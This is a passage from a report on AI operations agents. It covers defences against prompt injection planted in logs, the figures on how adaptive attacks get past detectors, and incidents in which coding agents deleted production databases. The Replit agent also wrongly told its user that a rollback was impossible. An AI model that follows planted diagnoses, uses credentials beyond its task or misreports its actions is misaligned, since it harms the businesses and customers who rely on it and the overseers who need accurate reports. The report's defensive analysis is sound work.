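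### Where the filter can fail

The filter's perfect score partly reflects how the test worked. AIOpsShield uses the same crawler and request program as the attack to find places where outsiders can write, so the attack was unlikely to reach a field that the filter had missed. A different attacker might find a page that the crawler never visited. Pasquini and colleagues reply that the defender has the advantage, because the shop's engineers can read its source code and an outsider usually cannot. That argument is good when a company wrote its own shop but weaker when it runs somebody else's software.

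Templates also go out of date. Bilal and colleagues note that logs change as code, dependencies and deployment habits change. AIOpsShield alters only the lines that match a template, so if a release rewords an error message, outsiders' text can get through again until the organisation repeats the set-up. The organisation could withhold every line that matches no template, but new releases often cause faults, and the agent would then miss new error messages that might explain them.

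Pasquini and colleagues accept that the filter may not fully clean records that have no regular layout for a template to match. The filter also does not cover support tickets, runbooks or replies from tools.

An attacker who adapted to the filter might also deliberately cause errors instead of writing text. The filter removes what visitors typed, but visitors can still control which errors occur, how many and when. A burst of failed checkouts looks like a fault even if labels have replaced all the names in it. This method gives the attacker much less control, because they cannot use a burst of errors to recommend a particular server version, but it might still trigger an unnecessary restart.

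### Marking the text instead of removing it

A milder approach lets the agent read outsiders' text but marks it as data. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a proposal for investigating intrusions using decoy resources, would separate the evidence fields that the cloud provider fills in from those that the client supplies. Software would limit the length of the client's fields, neutralise special characters and enclose the text in markers, and an instruction would tell the model that the enclosed text is data. The proposal lists the problem as identified but not yet mitigated.

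Pandey and Bhujang tested a similar arrangement on their log-reading assistant. Enclosing each field in tags and telling the model not to trust the contents lowered the average success rate of the attacks from 26.6% to 17.3%. When they also replaced suspicious phrases, the rate fell to 13.2%. Their strictest defence, which combined the tags with a fixed set of permitted answers, lowered it to 11.8%.

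The individual results behind these averages vary widely. With tags alone, the false claim of authority got 15% of attacks labelled harmless, down from 68%, but the figure rose to 33% when the fixed answers were added. Even with tags, the imitation of the log's end corrupted 75% of summaries, and its success rate against the advice task barely changed, from 39% to 37%. Tags don't remove the attacker's words, so the model may still follow them.

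### Detecting hostile text

Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors on their false diagnoses: Microsoft's PromptShields, Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, and DataSentinel, a research model trained against simulated attackers who adapt. Each detector checked every line the system returned to the agent. PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None flagged a clean line.

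A detector could reject a planted diagnosis only if it already had the correct diagnosis of the errors, which is what the agent is trying to find.

The layout of a log can also hide text that a detector would otherwise catch. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) placed 32 harmful instructions, most of them written as repair steps, in realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's detector caught one, which contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". An open-source detector from ProtectAI also caught one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. All three recognised the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. The AWS product in the comparison does not inspect tool results, which is how logs reach an agent.

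The agent's model may detect hostile text, but that does not always prevent harm. In one of Shah's trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data. It then ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting if the test software had not intercepted it. An organisation that relies on such warnings therefore needs ordinary code that stops the action when the model raises one.

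### A screening proxy for security alerts

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher detection rate. The paper's system helps security teams respond to alerts. A language model reads each incident and recommends a response from a fixed list of actions, and a proxy screens everything sent to and from the model.

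The proxy first uses a model to check whether the input only describes an attack or also contains instructions from the attacker. For example, it should pass a record of a failed administrator login but block the same record if it includes an order to ignore previous instructions. The main model receives only input that passes this check. A second check then searches the main model's answer for personal data, private network addresses and similar secrets copied from the logs. Koutidis and colleagues publish results for the input check but no separate score for the output check.

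They tested the proxy on 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines, using a 14-billion-parameter model on a single Apple computer. To reduce the work, they also tried running a simple pattern filter before the proxy, and a "cascade" in which a smaller model reads each input first and forwards only suspicious ones to the proxy.

| Set-up | Hostile inputs caught | False alarms in 1,000 | Median delay | Model calls per request |
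|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the proxy | 25.0% | 0 | 0.31 s | 1 |
| Full proxy | 94.5% | 1 | 14.14 s | 3 |
| Pattern filter, then proxy | 95.0% | 1 | 14.11 s | 2.88 |
| Cascade | 58.0% | 0 | 0.18 s | 1.15 |

The cascade is fast because the small model clears most inputs by itself, but it also clears many hostile ones, which nothing later in the system catches. When Koutidis and colleagues also sent the cleared inputs to the proxy, the detection rate returned to 95.0%, but each request needed 3.64 calls, more than with the proxy alone.

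### What the screening figures show

The 94.5% does not measure how often the proxy would catch a false diagnosis at the web shop. Koutidis and colleagues inserted 150 prompts into web requests and other log fields. The prompts came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, which test whether a chatbot will comply with forbidden requests. The other 50 inputs are versions of such prompts altered with look-alike letters, invisible characters, encoding or a false system heading. A recommendation to install an older server version contains neither a forbidden request nor a disguise. Koutidis and colleagues cite the attack by Pasquini and colleagues as the threat their input check addresses, but they did not test the check on the texts used in that attack. A model with instructions written for logs may do better than the three detectors that largely failed, but a direct test would be needed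 to show this.

The false-alarm figure is more relevant because the harmless lines come from real systems, but it is based on only one false alarm in 1,000 lines. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to about 0.56%. If the shop's agent reads a million harmless lines, the proxy would block about 1,000 of them at a rate of 0.1%, and about 5,600 at 0.56%.

Real alarms would be hard to find among these false ones. Suppose the million lines also include 100 hostile ones, and the proxy catches 94.5% of them. It would then raise about 95 real alarms and 1,000 to 5,600 false ones, so between one alarm in 12 and one in 60 would be real. An engineer checking them all may soon stop looking carefully.

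An intruder could also use blocking to hide a break-in attempt. The main model never receives a blocked input, so adding an obvious injection to the attempt could make the proxy withhold the evidence. To prevent this, the shop has to treat every block as an alarm, which makes false alarms a bigger burden.

The delay grows with the number of steps in an investigation. In the trials by Pasquini and colleagues, the strongest agent averaged between 12 and 21 steps when it inspected the applications on a schedule. If each step needs one screened call on similar hardware, the proxy adds roughly three to five minutes, about as long as the whole outage in Microsoft's demonstration. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable where a person approves each response, but too long for tasks such as checking logins in real time.

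### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A real attacker can revise a planted text that fails. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite planted texts over six rounds for each target. The model received only the success rate of each text, with no information about which defence was in use. The web shop's attacker could get similar feedback, for example by checking from outside whether the server's version had changed.

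The targets were agents that handle payments, messages, travel bookings and similar errands. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, the attacks got past three filters at these rates:

| Filter | Fixed text | Adapted text |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed so much harmless text that the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell by a quarter to a half. With a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against PIGuard only from 0.0% to 4.6%.

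How fully the user specified the task also made a large difference. Some tasks stated the exact action, such as changing an address to a given one, while others left the action to outside text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. On the second kind, adapted texts got past the three filters in 46% to 54% of cases with GPT-4o mini. The rate against PIGuard was 54.2%, compared with 17.3% on fully specified tasks. Ma and colleagues explain that when outside text can determine the action, an attacker can write ordinary-looking data that contains no instruction for a filter to find. An AIOps agent told to find and fix the cause of an alert is similarly vulnerable, since its operator does not name the repair in advance.

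Adaptive attacks also work on the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers raised the success rate against twelve defences from near zero to over 90%. By autumn 2026, less than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues then had a swarm of agents search for better attacks, sharing notes and lists of the best attempts. The swarm reliably misled models that had seemed robust, and every target became easier to mislead as the attacking model became more capable.

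They switched off the Gemini models' external defences, so their results don't directly measure how well detectors work. The swarm also received a graded score for each attempt, which is more than an outsider would learn from the web shop. But the test resembles the attack on AIOps agents in that a model could not resist merely by recognising something dangerous. The planted texts asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and installing an older server version can look just as harmless.

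### Keeping outsiders' data away from the plan

Other designs limit what hostile text can influence, on the assumption that it will get through. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values such as a name or a number. Ordinary code runs the program and calls the tools, so text that misleads the quarantined model cannot instruct the planner.

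This protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. In the web shop, the planner might write a program that uses the quarantined model to identify the failing service, then restarts it. Planted text could not add a downgrade to the program, but it could make the quarantined model identify the wrong service. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it, and security rules can block an action that depends on an untrusted value.

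This design works poorly for open-ended diagnosis. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that it cannot handle a task in which the untrusted data determine the steps, because the planner would have to read the data first. The engineer in the web shop sees failed checkouts, then finds that the database is refusing connections, and only then looks for a change in how the release uses those connections. She could not have planned these steps before opening the log. A planner can prepare branches for known faults, but an agent limited to those branches loses much of its advantage over a script. Pasquini and colleagues raise the same objection to defences that depend on knowing in advance how a task should go.

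Shah and Kathrotia warn that if a system merges several records into one summary and labels it with the lowest trust level among them, a single untrusted record makes the whole summary untrusted. An AIOps agent reads visitors' text in almost every investigation, so a strict rule against acting on untrusted material would block nearly every repair. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or recording the source of each claim. Another system they describe, FIDES, can hide untrusted results from the model and refer to them by variable names, much as AIOpsShield uses placeholders such as User#12.

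In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced the agents' usefulness the most on four of the five models. Two other designs, Progent and DRIFT, restrict which tools the agent may call. They kept the attack success rate at 11% or less even on tasks that left the choice of action to the agent, partly because they gave the agent read-only access on many of those tasks. A remediation agent with read-only access could investigate a fault but not repair it.

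Estimates of how much these defences hinder agents differ widely. Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced success on ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which used a weaker open model, Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack did no better. But success on two groups of office tasks fell by about half, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will hinder agents less as models get better at planning and writing code.

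None of these tests involved repairing a running system. For now, the web shop could use such a design for faults whose repair it can write down in advance. For unfamiliar faults, it could let the agent investigate using cleaned telemetry and have an engineer choose the repair.

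## Unauthorised and non-compliant repairs without an attacker

An AIOps agent can also do serious damage with accurate telemetry and no attacker. In April 2026 an AI agent that was trying to fix a credential problem deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. (Production is the live system that customers use, as opposed to a copy for testing.)

Failures of this sort take three forms:

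- The agent does something its operator told it not to do. The web shop's owner forbids changes to the database during a sale, and the agent restarts the database anyway.
- The agent does something that its credentials permit but nobody intended. The shop gives it a key for managing web addresses, and the same key also works for deleting the database.
- The agent restores the service with a change that breaks a rule the alert does not measure. It opens the customer database to the whole internet, and the checkout works again.

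These two failures need different safeguards. Another written instruction is unlikely to stop an agent that has just ignored one, but removing its permission to take the forbidden action would. Removing permissions is less useful against a repair that breaks an unmeasured rule, because the shop's agent may need to change the firewall to do its job. Somebody has to turn the rule into a check that every repair must pass.

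### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this account, which he posted on X about 30 hours after the deletion:

1. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
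2. It came across a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.
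5. The volume held the production database. The database and its backups disappeared together, in nine seconds.

The next morning, rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his clients reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway confirms the main technical points. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, as it would have for any program with a valid token.

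The two accounts differ about the token and the backups. Crane says every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that this one had the widest scope. He accepts that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway kept them on the deleted volume. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

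Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also report a recovery, but the claim that it was complete comes from Railway. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, says instead that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data. This matches what Crane described before the recovery, so it is probably out of date.

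It is much less certain why the agent chose deletion. When Crane asked it afterwards, it listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. A language model composes such an explanation in reply to the question, so the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the earlier action.

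The rule the agent quoted also fits the case poorly, because it forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of program code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. Crane says his project had its own safety rules, but he does not reproduce them. The published evidence on PocketOS shows more clearly that the agent had a permission nobody intended than that it disobeyed an instruction.

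Another Railway customer had already lost a database to the same command. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user describes a database that would not start because two volumes were assigned to the same place in the file system. On 13 April 2026 the user tried to fix the conflict by deleting one of them, but deleted the wrong one. The user does not mention an AI agent. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to deletions made with the command.

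### The Replit and Kiro incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. By Lemkin's account, the project was under a code freeze (a ban on changes to the production system), and he had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

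The Replit incident is the clearest public case of an agent doing what it was told not to do. The freeze was only an instruction, and an agent working on development could still change production data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. An engineer who trusted the agent's answer might have given up on recoverable data.

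The third case happened at Amazon in December 2025. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who say AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not get a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required.

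Amazon rejected this account in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that was too broad, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to Amazon, the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for viewing AWS bills, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

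The interruption required both excessive permissions and the agent's bad choice to delete, so "user error" and "AI error" both contributed. Amazon is right that the agent could not have deleted anything without the permissions, but an engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a less drastic action. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, would help with both problems. The company also told the Financial Times that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report gives no figures.

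It is unclear whether there was a second outage. Employees described one that involved an older tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later wrote in a post that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false. These statements could both be true if the second event took place in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

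A similar dispute arose in March 2026. Fortune (2026) describes an internal Amazon document that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that an engineering team's error had caused it.

| Incident | The agent's work | What failed to stop it | What came back |
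|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Routine task in a test environment | A token more powerful than its owner realised | All data, according to Railway |
| Replit | Software development | An instruction to change nothing | The database, through a rollback |
| AWS and Kiro | Changes to a live service | The engineer's broad permissions, with no second approval | The service, after 13 hours |

All three were coding agents, and none was sold for remediation, so the incidents do not show how often Azure SRE Agent or AWS DevOps Agent would do the same. They are still relevant because the agents at PocketOS and AWS were doing remediation work. The PocketOS agent was repairing a credential fault, and an AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

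A more recent report shows how hard it can be to tell disobedience from misunderstanding. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told a coding agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but here pointed to the live files. When the agent cleared the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files. It may have been trying to follow the instruction. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is best read as an illustration.

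### Cyera's count of 188 cases

Cyera sells products that protect company data, including from AI agents, so it benefits if companies think the danger is large. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using sources including incident databases, the security press, safety research and forum threads. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out damage done by agents and group it, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases, of which 188 involved direct harm to an organisation with no outside attacker.

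Halamish and Tokarev list 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, which matches neither total. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. The 137 cases of damage consist of 65 deletions, 30 disruptions of service, 23 silent corruptions of data and 19 financial losses.

The examples also vary in quality. Several are complaints that users filed on the public issue tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One is a publicly accessible customer database behind the Sears chatbot, which sounds like a human storage error rather than an agent's action. Others involve robotaxis and trading programs. Three of the financial cases have the same bill amount, $47,000, so the study may have counted one event more than once.

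Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More agents would produce more accidents even if each one became safer, and journalists report such accidents more readily once the subject is in the news. For example, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports the loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality show. A later version of Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* acknowledges that the company's collection favours public and dramatic incidents and probably misses many that leave no trace.

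The study is good evidence that such failures happen repeatedly and that deletion is the most commonly reported kind of damage. It cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without harm. Cyera claims that its recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but this is a judgement made afterwards, not a test result.

### Repairs that clear the alert and break a rule

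An agent can also end an outage with a change that breaks a legal or contractual duty. Such a change is harder to notice than a deletion because the dashboard will show a success. If the web shop takes card payments and has customers in the European Union, it has to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

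After a release, the shop's web server has a new network address, and the database's firewall refuses its connections. The narrow repair is to admit only the new address, but admitting every address would also clear the alert. PCI DSS permits only necessary traffic into systems that handle card data and prohibits direct access from untrusted networks to systems that store that data. If the database holds only names and delivery addresses, the relevant rule is Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security appropriate to the risk.

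Human approval does not always prevent such repairs. In Microsoft's example, a person approved the repair that reopened a database server to public access. An approver who sees only the fault and the proposed repair cannot tell why a colleague blocked that access.

An agent might also turn off encryption to fix a fault. If the shop's security certificate expires, for example, browsers warn customers away from the checkout page, and the agent could respond by serving the page without encryption. This would breach PCI DSS, which requires strong encryption for card numbers on public networks. Turning off encryption between two servers on the shop's private network would not breach that requirement, but it might breach the GDPR, which names encryption as a measure to use where appropriate, or the shop's own policy. Pasquini and colleagues had to plant a false diagnosis to get their agents to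 weaken encryption, but an agent could choose the same repair without an attacker if a certificate were the real fault.

Some repairs destroy evidence. Suppose a web server slows down because an intruder is using it to mine cryptocurrency. The agent detects high processor load, deletes the server and builds a new one from a clean copy. This returns the load to normal, but it also erases the server's memory, its temporary files and any logs stored only on that machine. These may have held the only evidence of how the intruder got in and whether he read the customer database.

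The GDPR requires a company to document the facts, effects and remedy of every personal data breach, which is difficult after such a repair. PCI DSS requires companies to keep audit logs for 12 months, so the wipe breaches that rule if the shop had no copy of the logs elsewhere. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to have procedures that identify and document the root causes of incidents. An agent that often rebuilds servers therefore needs to save the evidence before each rebuild.

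In the last example, the shop's database in Frankfurt becomes corrupted, the cloud provider has no spare capacity there, and the agent restores the latest backup in Virginia. The GDPR lets data move freely within the European Economic Area, so a restore in Ireland would raise no question of transfer. A transfer outside the area needs a legal basis, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contractual clauses. The Commission's decision on the United States covers only companies that have certified their compliance. The agent therefore cannot tell from its telemetry whether the restore in Virginia is lawful.

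Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for others, as PocketOS does, needs its client's documented instructions to transfer that data anywhere, unless EU or national law requires the transfer. Restoring an old backup can also bring back records that customers have since asked to have erased.

### When the repair itself must be reported

Under EU law, an incident can be reportable even if there is no attacker. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" or disclosure of personal data. If the web shop's agent deletes the customer database by mistake, that is a breach, even if the shop recovers the data two days later.

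The shop must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches.

Other deadlines are shorter. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers energy suppliers, hospitals, cloud providers and many other larger organisations. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Under DORA, a financial firm must first report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

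Fully autonomous mode makes it harder to tell when a company becomes aware of an incident. An agent might delete data, restore most of it from a backup and close the ticket before anyone is at work, so no employee knows there is anything to report. European data protection authorities treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they expect it to have measures for finding out promptly. A company could hardly plead ignorance if its own agent had closed the ticket. The shop should therefore send a person every case in which the agent deletes, exposes or moves customer data, even if the repair succeeds.

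### Who has to approve a change

A harmless repair can still break the rules on change if nobody with authority approved it. Five sets of rules are especially relevant. PCI DSS and DORA each have a requirement on change, as does NIS2's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which covers cloud providers, online marketplaces and other digital businesses. The other two are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts.

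| Rules | Whom they bind | What they require for changes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, controls CM-3, CM-4 and AC-5 | US federal agencies; others by contract or choice | Analysis of the security impact, then review and approval; separation of conflicting duties |
| PCI DSS, requirement 6.5.1 | Organisations that handle card data | A recorded reason and security impact, approval by an authorised party, testing, and a way back to a secure state |
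| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Companies listed in the US | Effective internal control over financial reporting |
| DORA, Article 9, with its technical standards | Financial firms in the EU | Recording, testing, assessment, approval and verification of every change; approvers independent of those who request and make it |
| NIS2, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 | Certain digital businesses in the EU | Documentation, with testing and assessment beforehand according to risk |

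Although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not mention software changes, auditors who test a company's financial controls also examine who can change the systems behind the accounts. Suppose the web shop belongs to a listed company and an order is stuck in its database. The agent clears the fault by editing the order's status, and the accounting system now counts the order as a sale. The checkout repair has changed reported revenue without the approval of anyone responsible for the accounts.

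Fully autonomous mode conflicts with separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes or makes a change may not also approve it, because the agent proposes, approves and carries out the repair itself. Adding a second AI agent as approver may not solve this. DORA's technical standards refer to independent functions within the firm, and two agents that belong to the same team and read the same telemetry are a poor substitute for independent functions.

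The Kiro incident shows a less visible way to lose the separation. If a company treats an agent as an extension of the engineer who uses it, it may count that engineer as the agent's reviewer, even though the engineer requested the change and no second person has seen it.

DORA's technical standards allow a firm to assess and approve an emergency change after making it, provided that safeguards are in place. The NIS2 regulation lets an organisation depart from its normal procedure in an emergency if it documents the result and explains why it could not follow the procedure. These exceptions suit an occasional serious outage at night, but they are a weak basis for an agent that makes a dozen repairs every night, because the explanation would always be that the company had chosen not to have anyone available.

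### Whether a standard change can cover an agent

Many companies already make routine changes without individual approval. ITIL, a widely used guide to managing IT services, calls these standard changes and defines them as low-risk, well understood, fully documented and authorised in advance. The web shop might treat restarting a web server as a standard change, so that any engineer on call can do it.

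None of the five sets of rules expressly requires a person to approve each change, or expressly allows an organisation to approve an AI agent's repairs as a class. NIST comes closest to allowing this, because CM-3 lets the organisation determine which types of change need formal control. The company therefore has to interpret the rules, and an auditor or supervisor may disagree with its interpretation.

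The best reading is that advance approval can cover an agent if the class is narrow enough for someone to assess its effects beforehand. For the web shop, an approval could allow the agent to return the web server to the previous release, once per incident, if the current release is less than a day old and has not changed the database structure. An engineer can test that rollback, work out its effect on security and prepare a way to reverse it. Someone other than the person who built or runs the agent should approve the class. The agent then decides only whether the conditions are met, and the shop keeps a record of each use.

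An approval to "make whatever change the diagnosis requires" would not meet the same test. Both NIST and PCI DSS require an analysis of a change's security impact, and nobody can do that before knowing what the change is. These rules therefore exclude the arrangement that makers of remediation agents find most attractive, in which an agent with a full shell invents repairs for unfamiliar faults. A company bound by the rules can still use such an agent to investigate, and have an engineer approve any repair outside the approved classes.

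Approving a change in advance also doesn't make its result compliant. If the shop authorises its agent to open firewall rules and the agent exposes stored card numbers to the internet, the shop has followed its change procedure and still breached PCI DSS. The class of pre-approved changes has to exclude such results explicitly, for example by limiting the agent to a list of permitted addresses.

An agent's technical permissions must also match what it has been approved to do. If company policy allows an agent to restart one server, but its token can delete every volume, it is in the same position as the agent at PocketOS.

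### Repairs that spread a failure

A company usually assesses a standard change as a single event, but an agent can repeat the change many times within minutes, and the company may not have assessed the combined effect.

Suppose that the shop has grown to ten web servers, each working at 70% of its capacity, and that the agent restarts any server that exceeds 85%. If k servers are restarting, the remaining ones share the same traffic, and each has a load of

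70% × 10 / (10 − k).

One restart raises the load on the other nine servers to about 78%, which they can handle. Two restarts at once raise the load on the remaining eight to 87.5%, which is over the limit, so all eight look faulty to the agent although nothing is wrong with them. If the agent restarts a third, the other seven reach 100%, and the shop soon fails completely. Each restart is a permitted repair for the symptom the agent sees.

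Adding capacity can have the same effect. Suppose the shop's database accepts 100 connections and five web servers use 20 each. Pages become slow, so the agent starts a sixth server. That server needs connections too, and the database begins to refuse them.

Automated repair caused this kind of trouble before companies used language models for it. A recent example is the October 2025 outage that disabled many AWS customers. According to AWS's published summary, new servers came into service before their network settings had fully reached them. Health checks therefore failed on working load balancers (machines that distribute traffic), and an automatic failover system responded by removing capacity. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off automatic failover.

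A rollback can also spread a fault. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, mentions the trading firm Knight Capital when discussing cascading damage from AI agents. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers in 2012. The eighth still ran old code, which began to send unwanted orders to the stock market. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven correct servers, which then began to send unwanted orders too. The firm lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading.

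People made that mistake with a rollback, the repair that operations teams usually consider safest. An agent might recognise sooner that the rollback had made things worse, but it might also treat the growing number of errors as a reason to try the next repair, as Hochstein fears. Abdelwahab expects the same. He writes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person stops and asks for help, but he offers no measurements.

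The approval for a standard change should therefore limit how often the agent may make the change and on how many machines at once. In the example with ten web servers, a limit of one restart at a time would keep the load on the others below 78%, and the failure would not spread.

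## The agent's identity and permissions

Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the harm from planted diagnoses and honest mistakes, even when nobody recognises them. But these limits can't ensure that the agent chooses correctly. The web shop's agent could still take any permitted action at the wrong moment or because an attacker misled it.

### Authentication, authorisation and tokens

When the shop's agent asks the cloud provider to restart the web server, the provider checks which person or program sent the request (authentication) and whether that sender is allowed to take the requested action (authorisation).

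Most organisations grant permissions through roles, which are named bundles of permissions such as "web operator". A role gives the same permissions at any time of day. For finer control, a rule can also test attributes, which are facts about the sender, the target or the situation. For example, the shop could allow a restart only if the server is labelled "web" and no sale is running.

The agent proves its identity with a token, a string it sends with each request. A token can specify which service should accept it, what its holder may do and when it expires. Many tokens work for anyone who has a copy, so the agent at PocketOS could use one it found in an unrelated file.

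### Why remediation strains least privilege

Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its present task needs. This is simple for a program that makes nightly backups, because its owner knows the task in advance. A remediation agent starts with an alert, and the right repair isn't known from the alert alone. A burst of HTTP 500 errors might call for a rollback, a database restart or a firewall change. The organisation can grant permissions for all three beforehand, or it can make the agent stop and request permission during the outage.

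*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting service GitHub. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues, but an older, broad type of token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach. A narrower token would suit this task but not the next one, fixing a failing build, which requires writing code.

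*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers are tempted to give agents a broad set of tools and credentials at the start because agents are valuable for their flexibility. The paper also explains that least privilege applies at several levels. An organisation can limit which tools the agent sees, whether the current step may use them, which values the agent may pass to them, how much data comes back, and what a helper agent inherits. Even with only one firewall tool, the shop's agent might still be able to open the firewall to every internet address.

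Products also tend to grant permissions in large units. Microsoft says that customers can revoke Azure SRE Agent's access to a whole group of resources but cannot remove individual permissions. Even an agent with Reader-level permissions can close alerts and change monitoring settings throughout the customer's subscription (the unit in which Azure groups and bills resources), because every agent receives a role that allows this. An attacker who persuaded a Reader-level agent that a break-in was harmless might therefore get it to close the alert.

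Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the authority a task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one more than 30% of the time. *“Allow” to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports that agents operating mobile phones also granted excessive permissions in ordinary pop-up dialogs, with no attacker involved.

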